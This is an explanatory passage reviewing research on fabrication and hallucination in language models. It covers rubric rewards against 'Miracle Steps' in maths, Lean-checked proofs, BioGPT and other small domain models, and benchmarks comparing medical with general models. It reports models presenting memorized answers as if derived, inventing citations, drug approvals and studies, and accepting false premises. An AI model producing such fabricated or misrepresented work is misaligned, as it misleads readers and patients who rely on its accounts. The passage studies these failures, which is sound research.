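In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained this way. Some of its solutions went through confused or invalid steps and then abruptly reached the right result, which the team calls a Miracle Step. When the team made the model answer these problems without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many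 of the answers in pretraining. If so, more mathematical text can make this problem worse by giving the model more answers to recall and then present as if it had derived them.

Larger models also reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. The team picked 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly that way. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 were false positives. These rates are not typical, because the team chose questions likely to produce false positives.

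Mang and colleagues then changed the reward. A second model graded each full solution against a checklist written for that problem, and training rewarded high grades. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 tries for 62.6% of the problems from a 2024 competition, up from 26.7%. These gains came from the new reward, not from better pretraining text.

### Proofs that a computer checks

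A stricter check is to have the model write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. In *Construction-Verification* (2026), a model asked to prove a standard fact about convex sets cited a theorem named "convexHull_eq_sInter". The name is plausible, but Lean's library has no such theorem, so the proof failed. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) notes that most hallucinations in such a system result in no proof, so the system in effect abstains instead of presenting a fabrication.

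On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had already vetted that statement.

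People have to check the statement because Lean will verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean" could easily assume so.

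The kernel can also have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent. That kernel also accepted the Riemann proof.

### Training text, rewards or the checker?

Confidence that the Riemann proof contains no invented steps comes from the checker, since hardly anyone could have read the proof's 17 million lines in a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page guide for human readers, but as of November 22 it relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. His computer checks of the full Lean proof, by contrast, finished without errors and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

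A checker can't produce a proof, though. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally", so the models themselves must have improved. OpenAI's release is further evidence of this. According to Xena, three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 such papers, although others may contain undiscovered errors.

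It is harder to tell how much of that improvement came from training text and how much from reinforcement learning. Minerva and Llemma show that training on mathematical text helps a model solve more problems, but it is less clear whether it also makes the reasoning sounder. Wang and colleagues found that general Llama models had more false positives on a hard competition test than Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights did better than a Llama model with 70 billion. But the two families also differ in post-training, and the team selected answers with a scoring model from the Qwen family, which may have favored Qwen's answers. Mang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, and their results favor the reward used in reinforcement learning as the explanation.

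Recent models still fabricate when they write mathematics in ordinary prose. *QED* (2026) reports that, without a dedicated citation checker, "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 had errors. These included invented theorem statements, nonexistent web addresses, and real sources that did not contain the claimed result. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes models making up research papers and impossible constructions when they could not solve a university-level problem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that on BrokenMath, a test that asks models to prove false theorems, the best model produced a "proof" about 29% of the time.

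Such inventions are easy to miss. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in the middle of a proof can leave every later step locally valid, with no visible sign of the error. Lean would catch a false lemma, but most scientific writing has no equivalent. For a citation, the nearest substitute is to look up the source and check whether it supports the claim, which is also the idea behind retrieval.

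## BioGPT and other small models trained from scratch on one field's papers

Some developers have trained models from scratch using only one field's papers. By contrast, Google trained PaLM on general text before turning it into Minerva, and Galactica's corpus included encyclopedias, code and a little of the web. Whatever a single-field model writes must come from its field's papers or from its own recombination of them. These models are far smaller than Galactica, so they take little compute to train but are hard to compare with leading general models.

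Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known example, BioGPT, a Microsoft model with 347 million weights. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of 15 million papers from PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature, using only records updated before 2021. Training processed about 105 billion tokens, or roughly 7,000 per abstract, so it must have included each abstract many times.

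BioGPT has its own vocabulary of 42,384 tokens, built from the same abstracts. General vocabularies tend to break up technical terms. OpenAI's GPT-2 splits "thrombin", a blood-clotting enzyme, into "th", "rom" and "bin", pieces it shares with unrelated words. A biomedical vocabulary can keep the whole word as one token. The benefit seems modest. In *BioMedLM*, Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) trained small models that differed only in vocabulary. The biomedical vocabulary raised the score on questions from the US medical licensing exam from 33.1% to 35.0%.

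BioMedLM, released in December 2022, is a larger model of the same kind, with 2.7 billion weights. Its corpus contains 34.6 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and full articles, and training made almost nine passes through it. Bolton and colleagues compared it with GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size and a similar design, after fine-tuning both for each test.

| Test | GPT-Neo | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|
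| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 37.7% | 50.3% |
| PubMedQA (questions about abstracts) | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| BioASQ (yes/no questions about biomedical passages) | 67.1% | 95.7% |

GPT-Neo's corpus included the same PubMed text, which made up about an eighth of the total. BioMedLM's medical text was therefore no better than GPT-Neo's, but BioMedLM trained on little else and went over that text many more times. Apart from whatever the vocabulary contributed, the gains support the claim that training on narrower text helps a model get more answers right. But all three tests only require the model to choose among fixed options.

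### PubMedQA and "human parity"

In January 2023, Microsoft announced that BioGPT had reached "human parity" in answering questions about biomedical research. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the claim rested on PubMedQA, a test on which a larger version of BioGPT scored 81% and a single human annotator scored 78%. The original BioGPT scored 78.2%. The test has 500 questions, so the larger model answered 15 more correctly than the annotator did. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, who introduced the test in *PubMedQA* (2019), treat the annotator's score as a lower bound on human performance. They also note that answering "yes" every time would score 55.2%.

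Each question is a paper's title or is derived from one. For example, one question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) after the operation. The model receives the paper's abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. According to the abstract in this example, atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who did not.

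This test measures reading comprehension, since the prompt already contains the evidence, and a one-word answer cannot include an invented drug, trial or citation. "Maybe" is not an abstention, because the annotators used it for papers with mixed findings. Bolton and colleagues attached a classifier to BioMedLM that converted the model's internal state into a score for each option, so the model did not write its answers. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a harder version that removes the abstract, so the system has to find its own evidence, but the answers are still yes, no or maybe.

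Models can be accurate when given an abstract to work from but unreliable without one. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a contest to rewrite abstracts in plain language. In 2023, human judges rated the best system's versions as more accurate, on average, than those written by biomedical experts. The paper also warns that language models can fabricate entire abstracts, including study details and citations.

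### What BioGPT wrote without an abstract

Luo and colleagues also gave the name of a drug or protein to BioGPT and a GPT-2 model of about the same size, and had each continue the text. They printed some examples but did not score the results. Four of the examples follow, with the last column added for comparison.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | BioGPT | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylazine | The active ingredient in "bath salts" | A sedative used in veterinary medicine | A veterinary sedative |
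| Apricitabine | A drug tested against depression | An approved drug for blood cancers | An experimental HIV drug |
| CP-673451 | A list of numbers, up to 50 | An inhibitor of the enzyme neutrophil elastase | An inhibitor of a growth-factor receptor |
| BIIB-021 | A reference to an essay on the war on terror | An anti-inflammatory drug that blocks a bradykinin receptor | An experimental cancer drug that inhibits the protein Hsp90 |

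BioGPT described xylazine correctly and also put better-known drugs, such as the prostate cancer drug bicalutamide, in the right class. The three it got wrong are obscure compounds. This resembles the pattern in Galactica's citations, where inventions were concentrated among rarely cited papers, although a handful of examples can't establish it. Luo and colleagues counted the last two of the three as successes because BioGPT produced relevant descriptions where GPT-2 "completely failed". But BioGPT's wrong descriptions are more dangerous than GPT-2's list of numbers because they read like the first sentence of a real abstract, so a reader could mistake them for pharmacology.

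The clearest fabrication is about Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus that appeared in late 2021. BioGPT generated the claim that Omicron variants had been isolated from patients and "shown to be highly pathogenic in mice and ferrets". Its training text ended before 2021, so no abstract in it could have reported this. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that the model had no knowledge of Omicron but praised the text as more fluent and relevant than GPT-2's.

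BioGPT was trained on almost nothing but abstracts, and it can still write false ones. Its training text contained no forums, advertising or fiction that could explain this, so BioGPT is clearer evidence than Galactica that training on scientific text does not rule out fabrication. It does not show how often this happens, or whether the same model would have invented more after training on the web.

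In another example, BioGPT named hydroxychloroquine when prompted for a drug that can treat COVID-19. It added that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug in March 2020 and that the European Medicines Agency had done so in April and again in May. The model probably learned the false claim that hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19 from the many early papers that proposed it, but the approvals look like fabrications. The FDA had only authorized emergency use, which it canceled in June 2020, and the European agency never approved the drug for COVID-19. Luo and colleagues remarked that MedlinePlus, a US government health site, mentions the treatment. Hoifung Poon, one of the team, later told Futurism that the remark was meant to verify that the answer was not a hallucination. But the MedlinePlus page says the drug is unlikely to work, and its mention of the drug does not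 confirm the approvals.

In March 2023, Futurism's journalists published their own tests of BioGPT. When they asked how many ghosts haunt the average American hospital, the output was 1.4, attributed to nonexistent data from the American Hospital Association. Another answer described vaccines as "one of the possible causes of autism". When the journalists reworded the question, the answer was that vaccines do not cause autism, but it included the false claim that the US had withdrawn the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over concerns about autism. Futurism also reported invented citations. The ghost statistic is very unlikely to be a learned falsehood, but the vaccine claim may be one, since the medical literature contains papers that propose a link and many more that describe the idea in order to reject it.

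These examples are anecdotes, since Futurism did not report how many questions it asked or how many answers were sound. A question about ghosts is also likely to draw a nonsensical answer. Other coverage adds little. For example, *Hospital ghosts?* in Becker's Hospital Review repeats the same examples without a new test. Microsoft replied that BioGPT was a research tool and not meant for diagnosing patients.

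BioMedLM's free text has had even less scrutiny. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned the model on health questions and answers from websites and Wikipedia, then published five of its answers. They judged its responses generally accurate but noted persistent hallucination, "especially around numerical values". The model put vitamin D deficiency at about 1 in 10 Americans, but the team found 35% when they checked. The wrong number might have come from the web text used for fine-tuning.

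### A test on gene facts

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring fabrication in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. They put 1,600 questions to BioGPT, BioMedLM and several general models, such as which chromosome a gene is on or what the official symbol is for a gene's alias, and judged every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored zero even though the model had understood the question.

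BioGPT, BioMedLM and GPT-3.5 had the worst overall scores. The scoring was lenient towards the two biomedical models in one respect. They often failed to understand the question, which lost them no points, whereas a completely wrong answer lost one. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported average scores on the same benchmark, out of 1, of 0.04 for BioGPT, 0.08 for BioMedLM, 0.12 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for GPT-3.

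The results don't show that biomedical training increases fabrication, because the general models were also much larger and had been post-trained to follow instructions. The two biomedical models also received unfinished sentences to complete, such as "The official gene symbol of gene … is", which leave as little room for "I don't know" as Galactica's citation marker. Large general models invented answers too. When Shang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to convert gene identifiers from the Ensembl database into gene symbols, it was wrong 99% of the time without web access.

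### Chemistry models

Acharya, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Domain-Pretraining of Generative Large Language Models for Chemistry*, cite hallucination in specialized fields as a reason to build models for those fields. They trained a set of models called AISLE from scratch on 53 million abstracts, chosen with a focus on chemistry, and compared them with the off-the-shelf general models GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and BLOOM (3 billion).

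The main comparison used multiple-choice chemistry exams with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | High school, no examples | High school, three examples | College, no examples | College, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, off the shelf | 18% | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| AISLE, GPT-2 design | 27% | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| BLOOM, off the shelf | 23% | 23% | 23% | 28% |
| AISLE, BLOOM design | 21% | 25% | 26% | 35% |

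The AISLE models did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of their scores are so close to chance that they show little knowledge of chemistry.

The team also fine-tuned both the AISLE and the general models on five chemistry tasks, rather than on more papers. These included picking out chemical names in a text and giving a compound's molecular formula from its systematic name. After fine-tuning, the GPT-2-style AISLE model kept little of its advantage in labeling types of chemical name, scoring 0.82 out of 1 against 0.79 for ordinary GPT-2. The BLOOM-style AISLE model scored only 0.43, compared with 0.81 for ordinary BLOOM. The tuned BLOOM models sometimes returned nothing, and Acharya and colleagues did not find out why.

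None of this measures fabrication. A compound's systematic name encodes its structure, so a wrong formula is a mistake in derivation, like GPT-3's multiplication errors, rather than an invented fact.

### How much of the problem is size?

Results from these models are hard to interpret mainly because the models are so small. Galactica's largest version has about 350 times as many weights as BioGPT, and smaller Galactica models were much worse at recalling citations. BioGPT might invent facts about obscure drugs because a model of its size cannot retain the real ones, however good its training text.

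Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, measured how size affects long biomedical answers. They wrote 8,573 questions based on research papers, and their software splits each answer into claims that state one piece of information each, then checks every claim. The score is the average share of correct claims per answer:

DAHL score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (correct claims in answer *i* / all claims in answer *i*)

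Here *N* is the number of answers. An answer with eight correct claims out of ten contributes 0.8, and so does one with four out of five. Non-answers are excluded, so declining to answer does not lower a model's score. The method can detect invented claims that a multiple-choice exam would miss, but it does not separate them from false claims the model learned in training.

Seo and colleagues tested eight models, several in more than one size. Larger models made fewer false claims, but the improvement leveled off at around 7 to 8 billion weights. None of the eight was a biomedical model, so the results don't directly measure the effect of training on papers. However, BioGPT, BioMedLM and the general models matched with AISLE all have well under 7 billion weights, where size still makes a difference.

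Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a much larger model trained on papers also made false statements often. *The Dawn After the Dark* reports that the version of Galactica with 30 billion weights hallucinated in 51.7% of its answers to biomedical questions, compared with 53.3% for Falcon, a general model with 40 billion weights, and 63.3% for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion.

A fairer test would compare models of equal size, and BioGPT with GPT-2 and BioMedLM with GPT-Neo are two suitable pairs. Luo and colleagues published text generated by the first pair but did not count the errors, and Bolton and colleagues compared the second pair only on questions with fixed answer options. If the models in each pair wrote about the same common and obscure drugs, checking every claim would show whether training on papers reduced fabrication at that size.

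### Uses of small domain models

Bolton and colleagues make a practical case for small models. BioMedLM's training data is public, and the model can run on a laptop, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient data to an outside company. Most of the uses they list, which date from 2023, involve labeling or extracting information from a supplied text, such as sorting sections of clinical notes, finding disease names, and identifying links between microbes and diseases. On that last task, 82% of the links BioMedLM extracted were correct, about the same as for GPT-3.

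BioGPT was less precise at a similar task. When it was asked to list which chemicals an abstract links to which diseases, only 49% of its pairs matched the human annotations, compared with 44% of GPT-2's. But a researcher can check each pair against the abstract, which is much easier than checking a claim the model wrote from its weights alone. By 2025, Shang and colleagues were using BioGPT and BioMedLM as earlier-generation examples to compare with newer systems. Most of the medical models that followed started from large general models.

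## Medical models compared with general ones

By 2024, developers usually made openly available medical models by continuing the pretraining of a general model, such as Meta's Llama, on PubMed articles or clinical guidelines. Researchers can download both the medical model and its base model and test them as a matched pair, which they could not do with Galactica or BioGPT.

Most of these comparisons use multiple-choice exams, so they measure knowledge and not fabrication.

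### Do medical models know more medicine?

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, PubMedQA, and the medical subjects in a broad academic test. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights.

A model's score can change a lot with the layout of the prompt and the worked examples in it. The team therefore chose these separately for each model:

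1. It prepared 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three worked examples, which gives 110 combinations.
2. It tried every combination on up to 500 practice questions and kept the one that gave the model its highest score. If a medical model's developers recommended a format, the team used that and varied only the examples.
3. Both models in a pair answered the test questions at a temperature of zero.
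4. To check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance, the team drew a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. It did this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results lay entirely above zero, the medical model won the comparison. If they lay entirely below zero, it lost, and otherwise the two tied.

A year later, Jeong, Mani and colleagues extended the study to ten pairs and added questions about clinical notes, the records doctors write about their patients (*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

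| With three worked examples | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, seven pairs | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Questions about clinical notes, ten pairs | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

If medical training had no effect, chance would produce wins in about 2.5% of comparisons and losses in another 2.5%. Medical training evidently helped in some cases, but on the exam questions it did harm about three times as often as it helped. Only one medical model, BioMistral-7B, consistently beat its base model, and both models scored poorly. Two medical models that also take images did no better than their base models overall.

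The losses on clinical notes are striking because hospitals would want a medical model to read these notes. Typical tasks are deciding whether a note shows that the patient has asthma, or working out what an abbreviation means in context. The note contains most of the information the model needs, so knowing more medicine helps less than reading carefully. Clinical notes are also full of jargon and grammatical errors, so they look little like the research papers in most medical corpora.

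### Why earlier papers reported gains

The papers introducing these medical models had mostly reported that medical training improved scores. Jeong and colleagues trace the difference to how those papers made their comparisons. Some compared a medical model only with unrelated models, and others gave one side an advantage. For example, the Meditron paper compared Meditron, fine-tuned on an exam's practice questions, with a model that had only been given a prompt.

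Using the same prompt for both models can mislead, because each may do better with a different format. Suppose a medical model scores 60% with one format and 58% with another, while its base model scores 55% and 62%. The medical model leads by five points if both use the first format, but the base model leads by two if each uses its better format.

Jeong and colleagues reviewed the papers behind nine medical models or model families. Six compared the medical model with its base model, two partly allowed for the effect of prompts, and none tested whether the gains were statistically significant. Dada (2025) adds in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* that earlier positive results came mainly from multiple-choice tests, which may not reflect performance in clinical work.

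Medical training did bring a small benefit after fine-tuning. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test, the medical models outperformed the general ones by an average of 1.6% in accuracy on knowledge questions, but had no advantage on clinical notes.

One likely reason for the small effect is that the general models had already learned from medical papers. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, but it may well include the same PubMed articles that the medical developers added later. Newer general models have also overtaken older medical ones. On a public leaderboard of medical tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored the 70-billion-parameter Meditron.

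Another weakness of exam questions is that they have been online for years and may be in the training text. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) therefore used case challenges from two medical journals. On cases from *JAMA*, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4%, compared with 65% for Llama 3 at the same size. The gap was far larger between the 8-billion-weight versions on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where OpenBioLLM scored 30% and Llama 3 scored 64.3%.

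That 34-point gap cannot be attributed entirely to medical text. The general model was Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained to follow instructions. OpenBioLLM-8B started from the pretrained-only version, according to Jeong and colleagues. Some of OpenBioLLM-8B's failures may therefore reflect weaker post-training rather than anything it learned from medical text.

### Hallucination in 11 models

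A 2025 comparison of seven general and four medical models measured hallucination instead of exam scores. It used the Med-HALT benchmark, which has three reasoning tasks and four memory tasks. In one reasoning task, the correct answer is missing from the options, and the model has to choose "none of the above". In another, the model has to recognize that the question is nonsense. In the memory tasks, the model has to give a paper's title from its PubMed number or web address, or its web address from its title or abstract.

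The memory tasks resemble Galactica's citation test but use arbitrary codes. A PubMed number doesn't indicate the paper's title, so a model that has not memorized the match can only decline or make up an answer.

The researchers defined a medical hallucination as an output that is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision. This covers learned falsehoods and faulty reasoning as well as fabrication. By this standard, the median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. A Mann–Whitney test, which in effect compares every general model with every medical one, gave *U* = 27, meaning that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings.

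The general models included commercial systems such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.6%, or more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, Google's openly available medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

### Does size explain the gap?

The medical models in that comparison were small. Two of them, AlphaCare and MedAlpaca, were descended from Llama and had 13 billion weights each. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, but these are almost certainly much larger. The general models were also mostly newer, and their developers had put far more work into post-training. The researchers concluded that broad pretraining makes a model safer than narrow medical training does. Their results are consistent with that, but the results would look much the same if medical training had no effect.

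*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) offers a partial check because its four models are almost the same size. The models answered questions from PubMedQA and two collections of medical exam questions. The release dates in this table are for the base models.

| Model | Base model | Responses labeled as hallucinations | US licensing exam questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA, 7 billion weights | Llama, February 2023 | 57.3% | 74.6% |
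| Meditron, 7 billion | Llama 2, July 2023 | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion (general) | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 20.8% | 29.4% |

The medical models had more than twice the general model's rate even though they were about the same size, so size can't fully explain the difference. The rates also fall in the order in which the base models came out, from the medical model with the oldest base to the general model with the newest. Four models are too few to prove that age is the cause, but the pattern gives no reason to blame the medical text.

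In the last column, "hallucination" seems to mean little more than getting the answer wrong. Someone guessing blindly among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate for PMC-LLaMA and Meditron on the licensing exam.

Jeong and colleagues tested matched pairs, which ruled out effects of age and size, and the general models had no such large lead there. The best general models therefore probably lead medical ones mostly because they are larger, newer and better post-trained. The reason for the lead matters little to a hospital that wants the most reliable system. As heise's *Medicine* reports, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also beat two specialized clinical tools in all three areas of a 2026 study, although such tools may depend on retrieval as much as on medical training.

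The 11-model comparison also suggests that many of the errors had little to do with missing knowledge. Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures in reasoning about causes or the order of events. Adding medical papers to the training text would not obviously fix those. However, three of the benchmark's seven tasks test reasoning, which may have raised the share of such errors.

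### Med-PaLM: more complete answers, but no fewer errors

Google's first Med-PaLM, described in *Nature* in 2023, allows a closer comparison. Google made it from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions. Clinicians rated long answers from both models to 140 health questions of the kind the public asks.

The clinicians found inappropriate or incorrect content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's, and 1.4% of those written by other clinicians. With 140 questions, the gap between the two models is about four answers, which could easily be due to chance, so the ratings don't show that either model made fewer errors than the other.

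Med-PaLM did improve on other measures. It left out important information in about 15% of its answers, compared with nearly half for Flan-PaLM. This may help explain why errors did not fall, since a fuller answer makes more claims that could be wrong.

Med-PaLM is also a poor test of the effect of training on medical text, because Google did not train it on medical papers. Google used instruction prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a short sequence of numbers placed before each question. Google fitted these numbers to a few dozen example answers from clinicians, which is enough to teach a model what a good medical answer looks like but too few to teach it much medicine.

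### MedGemma and Gemma 3

The best evidence that medical training reduces hallucination comes from *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2025). They red-teamed 15 models, deliberately probing them for failures. Two were medical models, MedGemma (27 billion weights) and HuatuoGPT-o1 (70 billion).

In the hallucination test, each model answered 131 fixed prompts, whereas in most of the study automated agents kept rewording their questions until the model failed. A physician had selected the prompts from an earlier collection because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated on all of them. A detector built from OpenAI models checked the responses for seven kinds of error, including false medical facts, fabricated or misrepresented citations, faulty reasoning and unsafe advice.

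The medical models hallucinated in 64% of their responses and the general ones in 67%. That difference is too small to be good evidence that the medical models hallucinate less. With 131 prompts, the standard error of a single model's rate is about four percentage points, and the medical average covers only two models. The hallucination detector correctly classified 81.9% of 260 labeled responses, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of those without hallucinations. The choice of prompts may also have put some general models at a disadvantage, since OpenAI's newer models could share weaknesses with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

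The comparison between MedGemma and its base model, Gemma 3, is more informative. Pan and colleagues report that MedGemma did significantly better in all seven categories, one of which covers fabricated citations. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain this, because neither model comes from OpenAI. Size and architecture can't explain it either. MedGemma therefore shows a real gain over its base model, measured on free-text answers rather than exam options.

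The cause of the gain is less clear. Pan and colleagues describe MedGemma as medically fine-tuned, so it may have improved through practice on medical questions and answers rather than through a curated corpus of papers. Such practice could teach a model to be more careful, or to answer in a style that a detector is less likely to flag. Medical training also didn't remove all of Gemma's weaknesses. When Pan and colleagues changed the instructions on a medical exam to allow for more than one correct option, the scores of MedGemma and Gemma 3 both fell by more than 35%, while four leading models still scored above 90%.

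### False premises about medical images

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, got a much less favorable result for MedGemma. They tested ten models that accept images as well as text on 1,000 questions about CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and tissue samples. The version of Alibaba's general model Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights answered 64.2% correctly, while MedGemma, at the same size, answered 27.0% correctly. Qwen3-VL led on every type of image, by 29 points on heart tracings and by up to 46 points on MRI scans.

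A quarter of the questions were ordinary questions about what an image shows, and the rest contained a trap. Some came with the wrong type of image, such as a heart tracing with a question about a CT scan. Others assumed something the image did not support, or openly suggested a false clinical claim.

| Share answered correctly | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | MedGemma, 4 billion | MedGemma, 27 billion | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion |
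|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 64.8% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 55.6% |
| Wrong type of image | 97.6% | 52.4% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| False premise | 74.8% | 2.4% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| False suggestion | 19.6% | 2.0% | 21.2% | 3.6% |
| All questions | 64.2% | 27.0% | 57.1% | 40.0% |

Very little of the gap comes from understanding ordinary images. Each kind of question makes up a quarter of the test, so the 13.6-point lead on ordinary questions adds only 3.4 points to the overall gap of 37.2, while questions with false premises add 18.1. The small MedGemma mostly failed because it accepted whatever premise the question contained.

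The results for the two sizes of MedGemma support this reading. Both answered 51.2% of the ordinary questions correctly, but the larger one rejected false premises 70.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the smaller. When Cao and Peng ranked the models across 20 combinations of image and question type, they found no statistically significant difference between the larger MedGemma and the top-ranked models.

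General models also missed false premises. Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same family as Qwen3-VL, detected only 20.0% of them, and its smaller version scored lower overall than the small MedGemma.

Cao and Peng also compared two older models with 7 billion weights. The general model LLaVA-1.5 answered 40.3% of the questions correctly, while the medical model LLaVA-Med answered 7.5% correctly and caught none of the false premises. The two aren't a matched pair, because LLaVA-Med, according to Jeong and colleagues, descends from the first version of LLaVA rather than LLaVA-1.5. But *MedVH*, an earlier benchmark that uses mainly chest X-rays, reports a similar pattern. Its medical models did better than general ones on standard medical tasks but hallucinated more, and they were no more reliable when a question was misleading.

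Fine-tuning on small medical datasets may encourage a model to accept false premises. If every training question is sound and gets a direct answer, the model sees no examples of rejecting a question. Developers can try to preserve the effects of the base model's earlier post-training by mixing general examples into the medical ones. The Marmoka medical models, built on Llama 3.1, were trained on medical text combined with general instructions to preserve their ability to follow instructions. Such mixing may or may not also preserve a model's resistance to false premises.

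### Why the results disagree

The Qwen and MedGemma families rank in opposite order in the two studies. MedGemma hallucinated in 65.1% of its responses to Pan and colleagues' text prompts, compared with 77.4% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. On Cao and Peng's images, the smallest Qwen3-VL outperformed even the larger MedGemma. Pan and colleagues also found no relationship between model size and hallucination, while Cao and Peng found that accuracy rose with size in all four families they could compare.

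Accounting for the base models removes much of this disagreement. Cao and Peng did not test Gemma 3, so their results can't show what medical training did to it. MedGemma could hallucinate less than Gemma 3 and still do worse than Qwen3-VL, if Gemma 3 was the weaker starting point for medical images. An effect of size is likewise easier to see within a model family, where models share most of their design and training, than across families, where differences in data and post-training can hide it.

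The tasks also differ, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Pan and colleagues had models write free text, where an error could be a made-up citation or a wrong fact about a drug. In the image benchmark, the false statement is usually in the question, and the model fails by accepting it. That failure matters for safety, but it is not strictly fabrication, because the model did not invent the falsehood.

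Studies also appear to conflict on whether reasoning reduces hallucination. In the 11-model comparison, asking a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. Pan and colleagues found that models with built-in reasoning hallucinated slightly more than those without it (68.7% compared with 64.7%) and made citation errors in more of their responses (20% compared with 15.4%). The 11-model comparison tested the same models with and without the instruction, while Pan and colleagues compared different models, which also differed in many other ways. A longer chain of reasoning also gives a detector more statements to flag, much as Med-PaLM's fuller answers gave clinicians more to fault.

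Apart from the mismatched comparisons, there is little evidence on fabrication itself. Med-PaLM made about as many errors as Flan-PaLM, and MedGemma made fewer than Gemma 3, but neither result isolates the effect of training on medical papers. The published percentages don't show how often each model declined to answer, which also matters. These results suggest that medical training can reduce hallucination, as it probably did for MedGemma, but that developers can't count on it. The training text may also contain errors, which a model could learn.

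### Detecting hallucinations is a different skill

Some benchmarks test whether a model can recognize hallucinations in answers it didn't write. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, built from 10,000 questions in PubMedQA. For each question, a general model wrote a false answer of about the same length as the true one. The model under test must decide whether a given answer is hallucinated.

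To make the false answers convincing, the team showed three other general models each false answer next to the true one and asked which was more accurate. It rated each false answer easy, medium or hard according to how many of the three models chose it. If none did, the software revised the answer and tried again. After repeated failures, it kept the attempt closest to the true answer as an easy example.

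Pandit and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

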